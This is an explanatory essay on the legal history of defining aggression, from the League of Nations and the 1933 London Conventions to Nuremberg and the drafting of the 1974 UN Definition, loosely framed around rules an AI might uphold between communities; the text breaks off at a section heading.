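# How international law defines aggression, from the League of Nations to the Kampala amendments, and what this means for an AI that enforces peace

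## What does "aggression" mean in international law, and who decides?

Aggression, in international law, is the unlawful use of armed force by one state against another, in its more serious forms. States have tried to define it more precisely since the 1920s. The main results are the London Conventions of 1933, the definition annexed to UN General Assembly Resolution 3314 in 1974 (the 1974 Definition), and the definition of the crime of aggression that states added to the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), at a conference in Kampala in 2010. Governments still disagree about whether aggression includes arming rebels, hostile broadcasts, trade embargoes and strikes to prevent an expected attack. Anyone drafting non-aggression rules for an AI system to uphold between communities would have to settle the same points.

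Part of the difficulty is that "aggression" can refer to the conduct of a state or the crime of an individual. A state commits an act of aggression, and the person who plans or starts it, usually a political or military leader, may be guilty of the crime of aggression. A court cannot convict a leader of the crime unless the state committed an act of aggression, but a particular minister or general can be innocent even if it did.

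### From restricting war to banning force

Until after the First World War, most lawyers treated going to war as a policy decision that international law did not forbid. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the first world organisation for keeping the peace, only partly changed this. In Article 10 the members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against "external aggression", which the drafters left undefined. To delay war, the Covenant required a state with a serious dispute to take it to arbitration, to a court or to the League's Council, and then wait three months after the ruling or report before fighting. The state could not go to war with an opponent that complied with the ruling, or with a Council report accepted by every Council member outside the dispute. But if the Council split, each state kept the right to do what it thought necessary "for the maintenance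 of right and justice". Because the Council had six months to report, a government could then attack lawfully after waiting nine months in total.

A member that went to war in breach of these rules counted as having made war on all the others, and they had to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. But the Council could only recommend what troops each government should send.

Fifteen states closed the gap on paper when they signed the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928), better known as the Kellogg-Briand Pact, in Paris on 27 August 1928. They condemned "recourse to war for the solution of international controversies", renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and agreed to seek settlement of all disputes only by peaceful means. By 1939 the Pact bound 63 nations, including Germany, Italy and Japan. But the parties had renounced "war", so a government could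 send in its army and deny that it was at war, and they had set up nobody to judge or punish a breach. According to World History Commons, an online collection of teaching materials, many people therefore regard the Pact as a failure, but it gave a legal basis to the later prosecutions at Nuremberg and Tokyo, and similar wording went into the UN Charter.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 is still the basic law on aggression. It covers the subject in three articles, each of which uses a different term.

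Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits members from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The word "force" replaced "war", so the ban applies even when a government has not declared war.

Under Article 39, the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security, determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". Any of these three findings allows it to order sanctions under Article 41 or military action under Article 42. The Council can therefore use these powers without calling anything aggression, and it has mostly preferred to avoid the word.

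Article 51 allows a state under "armed attack" to defend itself, and other states to help it, until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. These states must immediately report their actions to the Council.

The Charter does not define force, act of aggression or armed attack. On the usual reading, force is the widest term and an armed attack must be a graver use of force, so a state can suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force.

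### How Nuremberg convicted without a definition

The surviving leaders of Nazi Germany were the first people to stand trial for aggression. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union set up the court in August 1945, and the *Charter of the International Military Tribunal* (1945) gave it the power to try "crimes against peace". These were planning, preparing, initiating or waging a war of aggression or a war in violation of treaties, or joining a common plan to do so. Holding high office, even as head of state, was no defence. The four governments did not define "war of aggression".

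Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, said in his opening speech on 21 November 1945 that the lack of a definition was "perhaps a weakness in this Charter". He said the subject was full of difficulty in the abstract, and that letting the defence range widely over it would involve the judges in insoluble political issues. But he thought the wars before the court raised nothing new, and he offered a working test taken largely from one of the 1933 London Conventions, under which the aggressor is the first state to commit one of a short list of acts, such as invading another state.

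The judges went through the campaigns one at a time and asked what the German documents showed, without adopting Jackson's list or one of their own. Ferencz's *Defining International Aggression* (digital edition, 2013) reprints long extracts from the judgment. According to the record of a meeting on 5 November 1937, Hitler told his commanders that Germany's problem could be solved "only by way of force" and discussed seizing Austria and Czechoslovakia. Defence counsel argued that many people in Germany and Austria had wanted the union of the two countries and that it had happened without bloodshed. The judges thought this immaterial, since the German army had stood ready to crush any resistance. Germany had claimed that it invaded Belgium and the Netherlands because Britain and France were about to march through them, but the court found that the Allied staffs had planned only to defend the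 two countries. The judges also rejected the claim that the Soviet Union had been preparing to attack. They did not believe that anyone had ever honestly held that view, given how long the Germans had been planning to exploit and settle Soviet land.

So the court relied on premeditation and the lack of any credible defensive reason. That was enough because these invasions were all clear cases of aggression.

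Defence counsel's stronger legal argument was that nobody may be punished under a law made after the deed. Before 1945, they said, no state had made aggressive war a crime, no statute had defined it, and no court existed to try it. The judges replied that the Tribunal's charter bound them whatever the earlier law had been, but they also answered the objection. They reasoned that the rule against retroactive punishment is a principle of justice, and that it does not protect a man who attacks his neighbours in defiance of treaties he knows about, because he must know that he is doing wrong. They held that states had made war as an instrument of policy illegal by renouncing it in the Kellogg-Briand Pact, and that those who plan such a war commit a crime. When faced with the objection that the Pact did not mention crimes or courts, they answered that the Hague Convention of 1907 did not either,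 yet military courts had for years punished soldiers who broke its rules on prisoners and poisoned weapons.

This reasoning is weakest in the step from "illegal" to "criminal". Courts had long tried people for breaking the Hague rules, but there was no such practice for aggressive war. To make up for this, the judges cited several declarations from the 1920s that called aggressive war an international crime, but one of the most important, the Geneva Protocol of 1924, never came into force. The argument about guilty knowledge is stronger when applied to a man who has signed a non-aggression pact and is secretly planning the invasion, though it would do little to justify punishing a general who honestly misjudged a confused border.

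Henry Stimson, who as American Secretary of State in 1932 had declared war "an illegal thing" under the Pact, thought the complaint was misconceived. Stimson (1947) argued in *Nuremberg Trial* that international law grows case by case, like the English common law, rather than being laid down in a code, and that Nuremberg was "a great new case" in it. On that view, a court may hold that one war was aggressive and leave later courts to settle the outer limits of the word, much as the Nuremberg judges did. The drawback is that those limits stay unknown until somebody prosecutes a hard case, and no international court tried another leader for aggression between the post-war trials and the end of the century.

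Once the judges had decided which wars were aggressive, they still had to decide who was guilty of them. The United Nations' *Historical Review of Developments relating to Aggression* (2003) treats these as separate questions throughout. By its figures, the court convicted eight of the 22 defendants of both the common plan and planning or waging aggressive war, and four more of the second charge alone. The other ten were not guilty of crimes against peace, although all had served the same regime. Guilt depended on a high position, knowledge of the plans and real participation in them.

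Later Nuremberg trials of lesser officials defined individual responsibility for aggression more precisely. Ernst von Weizsäcker, a senior diplomat, knew that Hitler meant to invade the Soviet Union, but he argued against it and took no part. An American court acquitted him on that charge, holding that knowledge alone is not enough. The same court reversed its conviction of his colleague Ernst Woermann over the invasion of Poland because he had mostly passed on instructions that the foreign minister had written, although the invasion itself was still an act of aggression.

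Another tribunal, in Tokyo, tried Japan's leaders for crimes against peace, and its charter did not define aggression either. The UN General Assembly unanimously affirmed the principles of the Nuremberg charter and judgment.

### Who can decide, and under what law

Four bodies can address aggression today, with different legal effects. The Security Council can make a finding under Article 39 and give orders that all UN members must carry out. It needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the decision. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto a finding against itself. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto, can condemn an invasion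 and recommend measures by a two-thirds majority. It cannot order them, and the UN Charter bars it from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is exercising its functions there, unless the Council asks. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides legal disputes between states if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Its judgments bind them, but if the loser refuses to comply, the winner can only turn to the Security Council, where the veto applies again. The ICC tries individuals, not states, and has had a definition of the crime of aggression only since the Kampala amendments.

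These bodies draw on two main kinds of law. A treaty binds the states that have joined it. Customary law comes from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it, and it binds states even if they have signed nothing, apart from a few disputed exceptions. The two overlap, and the Nuremberg judges remarked that treaties often only write down existing rules. A General Assembly resolution is neither treaty nor custom, though lawyers use it as evidence of what states believe the law to be. The 1974 Definition is such a resolution, and much of the argument about its weight comes from that status.

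### A raid across a river

Suppose forty soldiers from one country cross a river at night, kill three border guards on the other side, burn the guards' post and return home by morning. Their government says they were chasing smugglers.

If that story does not hold up, the raid was a use of force and broke Article 2(4). The country that lost the guards may shell the raiders' barracks the next day only if the raid was also an armed attack, and then only within the limits of self-defence. In that case its allies may help. If the raid fell short of an armed attack, the shelling would itself be an unlawful use of force, and the country could only protest or turn to the Council or the ICJ.

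The Security Council decides whether other countries must cut off trade with the raiders' state. It may call the raid an act of aggression or, more cautiously, a threat to the peace, if no permanent member vetoes the decision. The ICC could convict the minister who ordered the raid only if it had jurisdiction and found a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter, the threshold that states agreed on at Kampala. A raid that killed three people in one night would probably not meet that threshold.

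The Council may take weeks to answer, and a court may take years. But the victim's government has to judge within hours whether it has suffered an armed attack, because Article 51 lets it act before anyone else has ruled.

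## How did states first try to define aggression between 1923 and 1933?

Governments that might have to send troops under Article 10 of the League of Nations Covenant wanted to know what counted as aggression. The question became urgent in 1923, when the League was drafting a treaty that promised states help against attack if they limited their armed forces. The British politician Lord Robert Cecil led a special committee of the League's Temporary Mixed Commission on disarmament that tried to define aggression. The committee concluded in the League's *Commentary on the Definition of a Case of Aggression* that nobody could write a satisfactory definition.

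The League's military advisers thought that the two traditional signs of aggression, mobilising an army and crossing a frontier, had lost their value. Mobilisation now began in factories and warehouses, where a government could pass it off as ordinary business. By the time the army mobilised, it was too late to prevent a war. Crossing the frontier did not prove much, because a small state might have to cross first to seize a strong position before a larger neighbour could mass its troops. When two armies already faced each other at the border, it could also be very hard to prove which had crossed first.

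The committee therefore wanted to give the League's Council "complete discretion" and suggested six things for it to weigh: industrial and economic mobilisation, secret military mobilisation, an air, chemical or naval attack, the presence of troops on the other side's territory, a refusal to withdraw behind a line set by the Council, and an aggressive policy combined with a refusal to let the Council or a court settle the dispute. The two refusals are the most useful because the Council could produce that evidence itself by making a demand and seeing who rejected it.

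Article 4 of the League of Nations' *Text of the Treaty of Mutual Assistance* (1923) would have given the Council four days after fighting was reported to decide which side was the victim. The decision would have had to be unanimous, not counting the states involved. Eighteen governments approved the draft in principle, but others had misgivings and it never came into force.

### Refusing arbitration as the test

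In 1924 the League of Nations Assembly tried to identify aggressors by whether they had followed agreed procedures for settling disputes. States that joined its *Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (the Geneva Protocol) would promise to submit their disputes to a court, to arbitrators or to the League Council, and to accept the result. Under Article 10, any state that went to war in breach of these promises was an aggressor.

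Nicolas Politis, a Greek jurist, and Edvard Beneš, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, presented the text to the Assembly in *Arbitration, Security and Reduction of Armaments* (Politis and Benes, 1924). They thought that defining aggression was easy but establishing who had started the fighting was hard, since a state under attack fights back and both armies are soon in action. If the Council had to decide unanimously, a single member could block help for the victim, whether in good faith or not. If a majority was enough, a government that doubted the verdict might have to join in punishing a state it thought innocent.

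Once fighting had broken out, the 1924 Geneva Protocol presumed a state to be the aggressor in certain cases, unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise. The presumption applied to a state that had refused arbitration, defied the ruling, or broken the Council's interim orders while the case was pending. It also applied to a state that fought over something already ruled to be the other side's internal affair, unless it had first taken the matter back to the League. A single Council member friendly to the victim could therefore keep the finding of aggression in place, whereas under the 1923 draft the finding itself required unanimity, so a single member friendly to the aggressor could have blocked it.

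If no presumption applied and the Council could not agree, it had to order an armistice, and it could fix the terms by a two-thirds majority. Any state that refused the armistice or broke it was the aggressor. The Council then had to call for sanctions without a further vote.

Suppose two states both claim a port. One asks for arbitration, the other refuses, and a week later they are fighting in the harbour. Under the Protocol, the state that refused is presumed to be the aggressor, and nobody has to find out who fired first. If the state that asked for arbitration had lost patience and attacked, it would have broken the Protocol too, and Article 11 provided for economic sanctions against both sides if both were aggressors.

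Seventeen states had signed the Protocol by March 1925, according to a list in Hansard (1925), the record of British parliamentary debates. The Protocol also needed ratification by a majority of the Council's four permanent members, but France was the only one of the four that had signed.

Britain refused that month. Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, gave the reasons in another debate reported in Hansard (1925). Military experts had advised that Britain could not meet its obligations without larger forces. Americans, who were outside the League, seemed to see the Protocol as a possible cause of war. The states that felt most threatened would still have wanted separate defence pacts before they disarmed, and the Dominions and India could not accept the text. These objections mainly concern what Britain would have had to do once Article 10 had identified an aggressor, rather than whether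 it would have identified the right state.

Both the 1923 draft and the Protocol called aggressive war an international crime, and the Nuremberg judges later relied on those words. In *Delegitimising Aggression*, Sellars (2011) disputes the tribunals' account. She argues that international law moved towards prohibiting aggressive war in the 1920s and 1930s, but that there were no legal milestones towards making it a crime. Even Lloyd George's proposal to try the former Kaiser for starting the First World War failed. Neither League text ever became binding, which supports her argument.

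### "A trap for the innocent"

Chamberlain also objected to defining aggression at all. In 1927 the League Assembly unanimously adopted a Polish resolution against wars of aggression, and members of Parliament asked him what the term meant. He replied that it was easier to recognise such wars than to define them, and that any precise test fixed in advance might trap the innocent party (Hansard, 1927). When a critic asked what use the words "of aggression" were if nobody could define them, he said this was "a matter for argument".

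Ramsay MacDonald, who had been prime minister when the League drew up the Protocol, pressed Chamberlain again eight days later. Hansard records him defending the arbitration test as "no question of opinion, but simply a question of ascertainable fact". Chamberlain answered that a clever aggressor would make sure to pass whatever tests the League set and so escape blame, as the *Evening Star* (1927), a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *Disarmament*. Diplomats were soon quoting the argument that a definition would be "a trap for the innocent and a sign-post for the guilty".

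The 1923 committee had already described the kind of state that a definition might unfairly label an aggressor, a small country that has to cross the border first or lose the war. A definition can also show a guilty government how to avoid the label. This is a danger mainly when the definition's list of acts is closed, because the government can then look for a harmful act that is not on it.

Small states that expected to be attacked worried more about the body that would judge. Politis and Beneš had written in 1924 that a nation's existence could not depend on how one Council member chose to interpret the facts. Discretion also looked safer to Britain than to Czechoslovakia or Estonia, because Britain had a permanent seat on the Council and would share in its decisions.

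The two sides debated each other at the League's Disarmament Conference in 1933. Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet commissar for foreign affairs, had proposed a list of acts that would make a state the aggressor and a list of excuses that would not justify them. According to the minutes, the League of Nations' *Definition of Aggression* (1933), his colleague Dovgalevsky wanted the formula to be as rigid as possible because he thought a more automatic finding of aggression would be better for peace. Poland and Estonia welcomed the proposal, as did Czechoslovakia, which also spoke for Romania and Yugoslavia.

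Anthony Eden, for Britain, repeated the warning that a rigid test might brand the victim as the aggressor. Hugh Gibson of the United States said that some uses of force would always fall outside the definition, and that some of the listed acts would not be aggression in every case. The Chinese delegate, Lo, accepted that lists have gaps but thought examples were still better than an abstract formula, as long as nobody treated them as complete. Japan had been seizing Chinese territory since 1931 without declaring war, and Lo said the man in the street would ask what use a definition was while a known aggression was allowed to continue. The Japanese delegate doubted that anyone could identify an aggressor so mechanically.

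### Litvinov's list becomes law

The conference passed the draft to a committee under Politis. Britain, Germany, Italy, Hungary, Spain and Switzerland, a mix of large and small states, preferred an elastic definition, but the majority kept the list. Politis (1933) gave the majority's reasons in the *Report of the Committee on Security Questions*: governments would know in advance what they must not do, the public could judge a war even if no international body did, and it would be harder to shield an aggressor for political reasons. He added that a strict definition need not lead to automatic sanctions. This answered much of Britain's case against the Protocol, but it also meant that a finding of aggression might have no consequences.

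The conference never adopted the text, so the Soviet Union signed it with other states in London. The first *Convention for the Definition of Aggression* (1933), signed on 3 July, bound the Soviet Union, Afghanistan, Estonia, Latvia, Persia, Poland, Romania and Turkey, and Finland joined in January 1934. A second, signed the next day, covered the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Romania, Turkey and Yugoslavia. Lithuania and the Soviet Union signed a third on 5 July. The Soviet Union was the only great power among the twelve states.

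Under Article II of each convention, the aggressor is the state that is the first to do any of the following:

1. declare war on another state;
2. invade its territory with armed forces, even without declaring war;
3. attack its territory, ships or aircraft with land, naval or air forces, even without declaring war;
4. blockade its coasts or ports with warships;
5. support armed bands formed on its own territory that have invaded another state, or refuse that state's request to do everything in its power to deprive them of help and protection.

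Politis explained that a government was not responsible for armed bands on a remote border it could not control, as long as it had done what it could. Later law on armed groups is much more detailed.

Under Article III, no political, military, economic or other consideration can excuse these acts. An Annex gives examples. A state may not attack because of its neighbour's political or social system, bad administration, strikes, revolution or civil war. It also may not attack because the neighbour has violated its rights or those of its citizens, broken off relations, organised a boycott, failed to pay its debts or caused a minor frontier incident. The Soviet government had an interest in ruling out revolution as an excuse because foreign armies had intervened against it during the Russian civil war.

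The Norwegian delegate had worried that listing conduct that does not excuse aggression might make that conduct look acceptable. The Annex therefore adds that the convention does not legalise any of the listed conduct. A wronged state could still go to arbitration or break off trade, but it could use force only if it had already suffered one of the five acts of aggression.

The conventions did not mention crimes or punishment, which fits Sellars's account. Still, Just Security, an online forum on law and security, traces the modern definition of aggression to the conventions' list.

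### Who was first?

Suppose A and B are both parties to the conventions. On Monday A seizes the property of B's citizens and bans trade with B. On Tuesday B masses troops at the border. On Wednesday A's aircraft bomb a barracks in B, and on Thursday B's army marches into A. A is the aggressor, because its bombing was the first act on the conventions' list. The seizures, the trade ban and the troop build-up do not count. Politis confirmed that the victim may invade in return. The conventions set no minimum scale for an attack, so A would still be the aggressor if it had only fired a few shells onto an empty field in B.

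If B had learned of the raid in advance and sent its army across the border on Tuesday night, it would have fallen into Chamberlain's trap and been the aggressor, however good its evidence. The 1974 Definition later softened the rule by treating the first use of force only as initial evidence of aggression.

Suppose shells land on both sides of the border during the same night, and each government claims the other fired first. The test still has a right answer, but perhaps only the gunners know it. Someone on Politis's committee proposed that in doubtful cases the aggressor should be the state that refused to stop fighting and withdraw. The majority rejected this, although it would have worked without anyone knowing who had fired first.

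The committee supported a Belgian plan for fact-finding commissions. Each government that wanted one would have a commission of five foreign diplomats or military attachés already stationed in its capital, who could investigate at once. They could report facts but not legal opinions, and the host government decided what they could examine. The accused state could ask its own commission to investigate on its side of the border. The London Conventions adopted the definition but not the commissions. Two parties to the conventions could therefore each declare the other the aggressor and invade, and nobody was appointed to decide which was right.

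### The Soviet attacks of 1939-40

Within ten months the Soviet Union used or threatened force to take territory from six of the states that had signed its definition. It invaded Poland on 17 September 1939, just over two weeks after Germany had. The Soviet government said that the Polish state had ceased to exist and that it had to protect the Ukrainians and Belarusians living there. Article III ruled out any such excuse for an invasion. By claiming that Poland no longer existed, the Soviet government also denied that there was a state left to invade.

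In Finland the dispute was over who had fired first. On 26 November 1939 shells fell near the Soviet border village of Mainila, and the Soviet government said that Finnish artillery had killed four of its soldiers. Finland denied this and proposed a joint inquiry and talks on pulling back troops on both sides. The Soviet Union refused and invaded on 30 November. Historians generally believe that the Soviet side staged the shelling. The Soviet government also claimed that it was not at war with Finland, because it had recognised a puppet government there and was acting at that government's request.

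The League expelled the Soviet Union on 14 December 1939 and asked its members to help Finland, but it organised no joint military action, and Finland had to give up territory in March 1940. The definition had worked in the sense that other governments could see who the aggressor was. But Finland did not get enough help, and the London Conventions did not oblige the other parties to provide any.

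The definition's wording was weaker in the four remaining cases. In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia demanding new governments and free entry for its troops, and another to Romania demanding land. All four gave way. Since the list covered invasion but not the threat of it, Moscow could argue that the troops had entered by agreement. Litvinov's draft had included a clause on massing forces near a frontier, but Politis's committee left it out. A ban on threats, like the one later written into the UN Charter, would have removed the Soviet argument, but the Baltic states would still have had no ally willing to fight for them.

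## How was the 1974 UN definition negotiated, and what does it say?

Several delegations at the San Francisco conference of 1945, which drew up the UN Charter, wanted the Charter to define aggression or at least explain it. According to the UN's history of the negotiations (with an introduction by Elizabeth Wilmshurst, 2008), the committee in charge refused. Most of its members thought a definition went beyond the Charter's scope, and that modern methods of warfare would make it very hard for one to cover every case.

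The Soviet Union again proposed a definition of aggression in November 1950, a few months after the Korean War began. It was a list of acts much like Litvinov's of 1933. The General Assembly referred it to the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts legal texts for the Assembly. In 1951 the Commission decided that a list was impractical, tried to write a general formula instead, and failed. Jean Spiropoulos, the Greek jurist who reported to the Commission on the subject, thought that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition". The Commission still included acts and threats of aggression in its draft code of international offences, which would have left courts to punish aggression without a definition.

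### Four committees

In January 1952 the General Assembly declared that a definition was possible and desirable, and it later set up a special committee of fifteen states to write one. This committee met in 1953, received several drafts and decided unanimously not to vote on any of them. A second committee, of nineteen states, was still meeting in the autumn of 1956 when Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt and Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising. This committee sent the Assembly a summary of its members' disagreements. The third committee's only task was to advise when the Assembly should return to the subject. It met in 1959, 1962 and 1965, and each time it put the question off for another two or three years.

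Wilmshurst attributes the delay partly to the Cold War and partly to a worry that any list of acts would be incomplete and therefore misleading. Suez, Hungary, Cuba and Vietnam persuaded some governments that they needed a clear definition more than ever. Others concluded that a definition would restrict the UN and make peace harder to achieve.

The fourth committee, of 35 states, began work in 1968 at the Soviet Union's urging. Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia six weeks after the committee's first session ended, and the United States was fighting in Vietnam, so each side had a current war to justify. In the United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on the Question of Defining Aggression* (1974), the Canadian delegate recalled that governments had often sought wording as strict as possible for states whose cause they disliked and as lenient as possible for the others.

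### The three drafts of 1969

By the spring of 1969 the committee had three rival drafts. The Soviet Union wrote one. Thirteen mostly small and medium-sized states, including Mexico, Ghana, Iran and Yugoslavia, sponsored another, known as the Thirteen-Power draft. The third, the Six-Power draft, came from Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The six sponsors still doubted that a definition was useful. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on the Question of Defining Aggression* (1969), they had submitted a text because they thought the other drafts were deepening the disagreement. Later that year Belgium proposed deleting a reference to "the urgency of defining aggression" from the resolution that extended the committee's work. The proposal failed by 56 votes to 15, with all six sponsors voting for it.

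The United Nations' *Report of Special Committee* for 1970 reprints the drafts, which differed on five main points.

| | Soviet draft | Thirteen-Power draft | Six-Power draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can commit or suffer aggression | States | States | States, and other political entities behind international boundaries or agreed demarcation lines |
| First use or intent | First use | First use | Intent, with five examples, such as taking territory or changing a government |
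| Listed acts of direct force | Declaring war; using weapons of mass destruction; bombardment; attacking armed forces; invasion, occupation or annexation; blockade | Declaring war; invasion, occupation or annexation; bombardment or use of any weapons; blockade | Invasion; misusing or overstaying permission to keep troops abroad; bombardment; other armed destruction; attacking forces, ships or aircraft |
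| Indirect force | Sending armed bands, mercenaries, terrorists or saboteurs, and other armed subversion | Not aggression; the victim may protect itself at home but may not invoke self-defence against the state responsible | Organising, supporting or directing armed bands, terrorism, violent civil strife or violent subversion |
| Security Council's freedom to decide | May declare other acts to be aggression | Keeps its Charter powers, with no express right to add acts | Applies the word "when appropriate" |

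The Six-Power wording on "political entities" fitted divided countries such as Korea and Vietnam, where some governments did not recognise the state on the other side of a ceasefire line. Opponents replied that most of these entities were genuine states, and that if the UN implied otherwise, they would find it harder to join.

The argument over first use and intent was more difficult. Supporters of an intent test said that the facts of an attack usually reveal its purpose, and that the test would exclude trivial border incidents. Critics thought it almost impossible to prove what a state had intended, and feared that a government could attack first and then claim it had only meant to defend itself. They also argued that without a first-use test, the Council would need a historical and strategic study to find out which side had been preparing for war. First use is easier to prove than intent,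 although the shelling at Mainila in 1939 had shown that a government can fake the evidence.

Many governments also thought a definition would be useless if the Council remained entirely free to ignore it. The Six-Power side answered that the Charter gave the Council the power to decide whether aggression had occurred, and that the Assembly could not take that power away.

Finally, the committee disagreed about whether it could settle these questions by a vote. One delegate argued that the Assembly could only declare what the law already was, and that its declaration would be worthless if six states with so much of the world's power said the law was different. Other delegates found this undemocratic, since the Charter gives the permanent members a veto in the Security Council but none over the development of international law. Some of them said that even a definition adopted by a simple majority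 could influence world opinion, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Sixth Committee* (1971) on a debate in the Assembly's legal committee.

In practice the committee negotiated until nobody objected. In March and April 1974 it divided the articles among small groups, chaired by Ghana, Guyana and Canada, which worked through the day and sometimes at night. The committee adopted the text by consensus on 12 April, and the General Assembly approved it without a vote on 14 December.

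### The general formula

Article 1 of the adopted text defines aggression as "the use of armed force by a State" against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the Charter, "as set out in this Definition". The drafters adapted this from Article 2(4) of the Charter. Among other changes, they left out threats, so massing troops at a border is not aggression, though it may still be an unlawful threat. They also added the word "armed", which excludes the economic pressure that some states had wanted to cover.

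An earlier version of Article 1 had referred to armed force "however exerted". Turkey wanted to keep these words because they pointed to indirect aggression, while Syria welcomed their removal. The negotiators dropped the phrase and instead added armed bands to the list in Article 3, which Britain thought was enough.

Some coastal states wanted the definition to mention territorial waters, but governments disagreed on how far those waters extended. The final text mentions sovereignty but not territorial waters. The Soviet delegate accepted "sovereignty" on the understanding that it added nothing to territorial integrity and political independence.

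An explanatory note settled the dispute about divided countries by saying that the word "State" applies without prejudice to recognition or UN membership and can include a group of states. This gave unrecognised states the protection the Western sponsors wanted without using the phrase "political entities", which their opponents wanted to avoid.

The American delegate took the closing words of Article 1, "as set out in this Definition", to mean that some illegal uses of armed force are not aggression. This reading fits the preamble, which describes aggression as the most serious form of the illegal use of force.

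### First use as evidence

Under Article 2, the first use of armed force in breach of the Charter is "prima facie evidence" of aggression, meaning it is sufficient unless something outweighs it. The Security Council may still decline to find aggression because of "other relevant circumstances", for example if the attack or the harm it caused was too slight.

The definition included the first-use test that the sponsors of the Soviet and Thirteen-Power drafts wanted, but it also left the Council free to consider other factors, as the sponsors of the Six-Power draft wanted. The phrase "other relevant circumstances" replaced an explicit reference to the purposes of the states involved. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted the phrase because they thought it already included purposes, while Mexico and Yugoslavia accepted it because they thought it did not. The Soviet delegate, whose government's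 draft had relied on first use, now also said that the Council must examine intentions.

The delegates also disagreed about what happens if the Council makes no decision. Mexico, Romania and France held that first use of force creates a presumption of aggression, and that only the Council can remove it. The Mexican delegate pointed out that the negotiators had written "although" the Council may decide otherwise and had rejected "provided that", which would have made the presumption depend on the Council. The American delegate, by contrast, argued that if the Council does not find aggression, one must assume that the evidence failed to persuade it.

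Suppose a permanent member of the Council bombs a neighbour's airfield before the neighbour has fired a shot, claims that the neighbour was about to attack, and vetoes the resolution condemning it. The bomber is still the presumed aggressor on the Mexican reading, but not on the American one. The Mexican reading fits the sentence better, since a Council blocked by a veto has not concluded anything. The American delegate relied mainly on the Council's practice of asking whether a finding of aggression would be justified, never whether it would be unjustified. Even if Mexico was right, the presumption does not oblige any state to act.

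The bomber can also argue that it acted in lawful self-defence, so its first use of force did not breach the Charter and no presumption arose. France, Romania, Yugoslavia and Madagascar disliked the words "in contravention of the Charter" for similar reasons. The French delegate warned that an aggressor would become the judge of its own case. The Soviet Union had insisted on the words because without them the presumption in Article 2 might have covered force that the Charter allows, such as military action authorised by the Security Council.

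Unlike the London Conventions, Article 2 lets a state that struck first explain why. This removes much of Chamberlain's "trap for the innocent", but a guilty government can give the same explanation.

### The seven listed acts

Under Article 3, a state commits an act of aggression, subject to Article 2, if it does any of the following, whether or not anyone has declared war:

1. invades or attacks another state's territory, occupies it as a result, however briefly, or annexes any of it by force;
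2. bombards that territory or uses any weapons against it;
3. blockades another state's ports or coasts with its armed forces;
4. attacks another state's land, sea or air forces, or its "marine and air fleets";
5. uses troops stationed abroad by agreement in breach of the agreed conditions, or keeps them there after the agreement ends;
6. lets another state use territory it has placed at that state's disposal for aggression against a third state;
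7. sends armed bands or mercenaries to carry out comparably grave attacks, or is substantially involved in them.

The Soviet and Thirteen-Power drafts had listed a declaration of war as aggression in itself. Other members disagreed, but they accepted a clause saying that the listed acts counted as aggression with or without a declaration. The Soviet Union had also wanted to single out weapons of mass destruction. As a compromise, the committee wrote "any weapons" and explained in its report that the phrase made no distinction between conventional weapons and others.

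Occupation and annexation caused a similar dispute. Some delegates saw them as acts of aggression and others as consequences of it. The adopted text lists military occupation, "however temporary", as an act of aggression if it results from an invasion or attack. The quoted words come from the Thirteen-Power draft.

Both sides also accepted items they did not much want. In 1970 some members had thought it unnecessary to mention blockades, but were willing to do so as part of a wider agreement. Others had doubted the Six-Power clause on troops who stay in a host country after its consent ends, though some of them would accept it on the same condition. The clause is broad enough that soldiers who leave their base without the host's permission could in theory commit aggression, but the gravity test in Article 2 excludes such cases.

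The sixth act of aggression, which appeared in none of the three drafts, is letting another state use territory lent to it to attack a third state. For example, a government that lends an ally an airfield becomes an aggressor itself if it lets the ally's bombers take off from there to attack a neighbour. Bulgaria objected that this "double aggression" would make it harder to identify the main culprit.

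The seventh act, which concerns armed groups, was one of the hardest to agree on. Earlier proposals covered organising and supporting such groups as well as sending them, but the negotiators settled on "sending".

Several delegations worried about a small change to the sentence that introduces the list of acts. An earlier text stated that these acts "constitute" aggression, but the final text states that they "qualify as" aggression, subject to Article 2. Romania and Madagascar preferred the earlier wording. Britain considered the listed acts typical examples, which become acts of aggression only if the Security Council says so. Under Article 4, the list is not exhaustive and the Council may add to it.

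### Landlocked states and fishing fleets

Two disputes about Article 3 were still open when the draft reached the General Assembly. In one, landlocked states wanted the item on blockades to cover a neighbour that cuts off their route to the sea. The Assembly's legal committee left the item unchanged but stated in its report that nothing in the Definition justified blocking such routes. This fell well short of calling the act aggression, and Wilmshurst notes that it did not satisfy everyone.

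The other dispute was about fishing. Japan said that an attack on its fleet would be equivalent to a blockade of its coast, so it wanted the Definition to cover attacks on "marine and air fleets" as well as navies. Ecuador wanted to delete these words because a coastal state might then become an aggressor by seizing foreign boats that were fishing illegally. Indonesia had similar concerns. The words stayed in, and the legal committee added that the Definition did not affect a state's authority to exercise its rights within its national jurisdiction, as long as it respected the Charter.

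This let Ecuador keep arresting boats and Japan keep protesting, but left undecided how far from the coast Ecuador's jurisdiction reached. A footnote to the Definition refers readers to both statements, which do not appear in the articles.

### Excuses, crimes and conquered land

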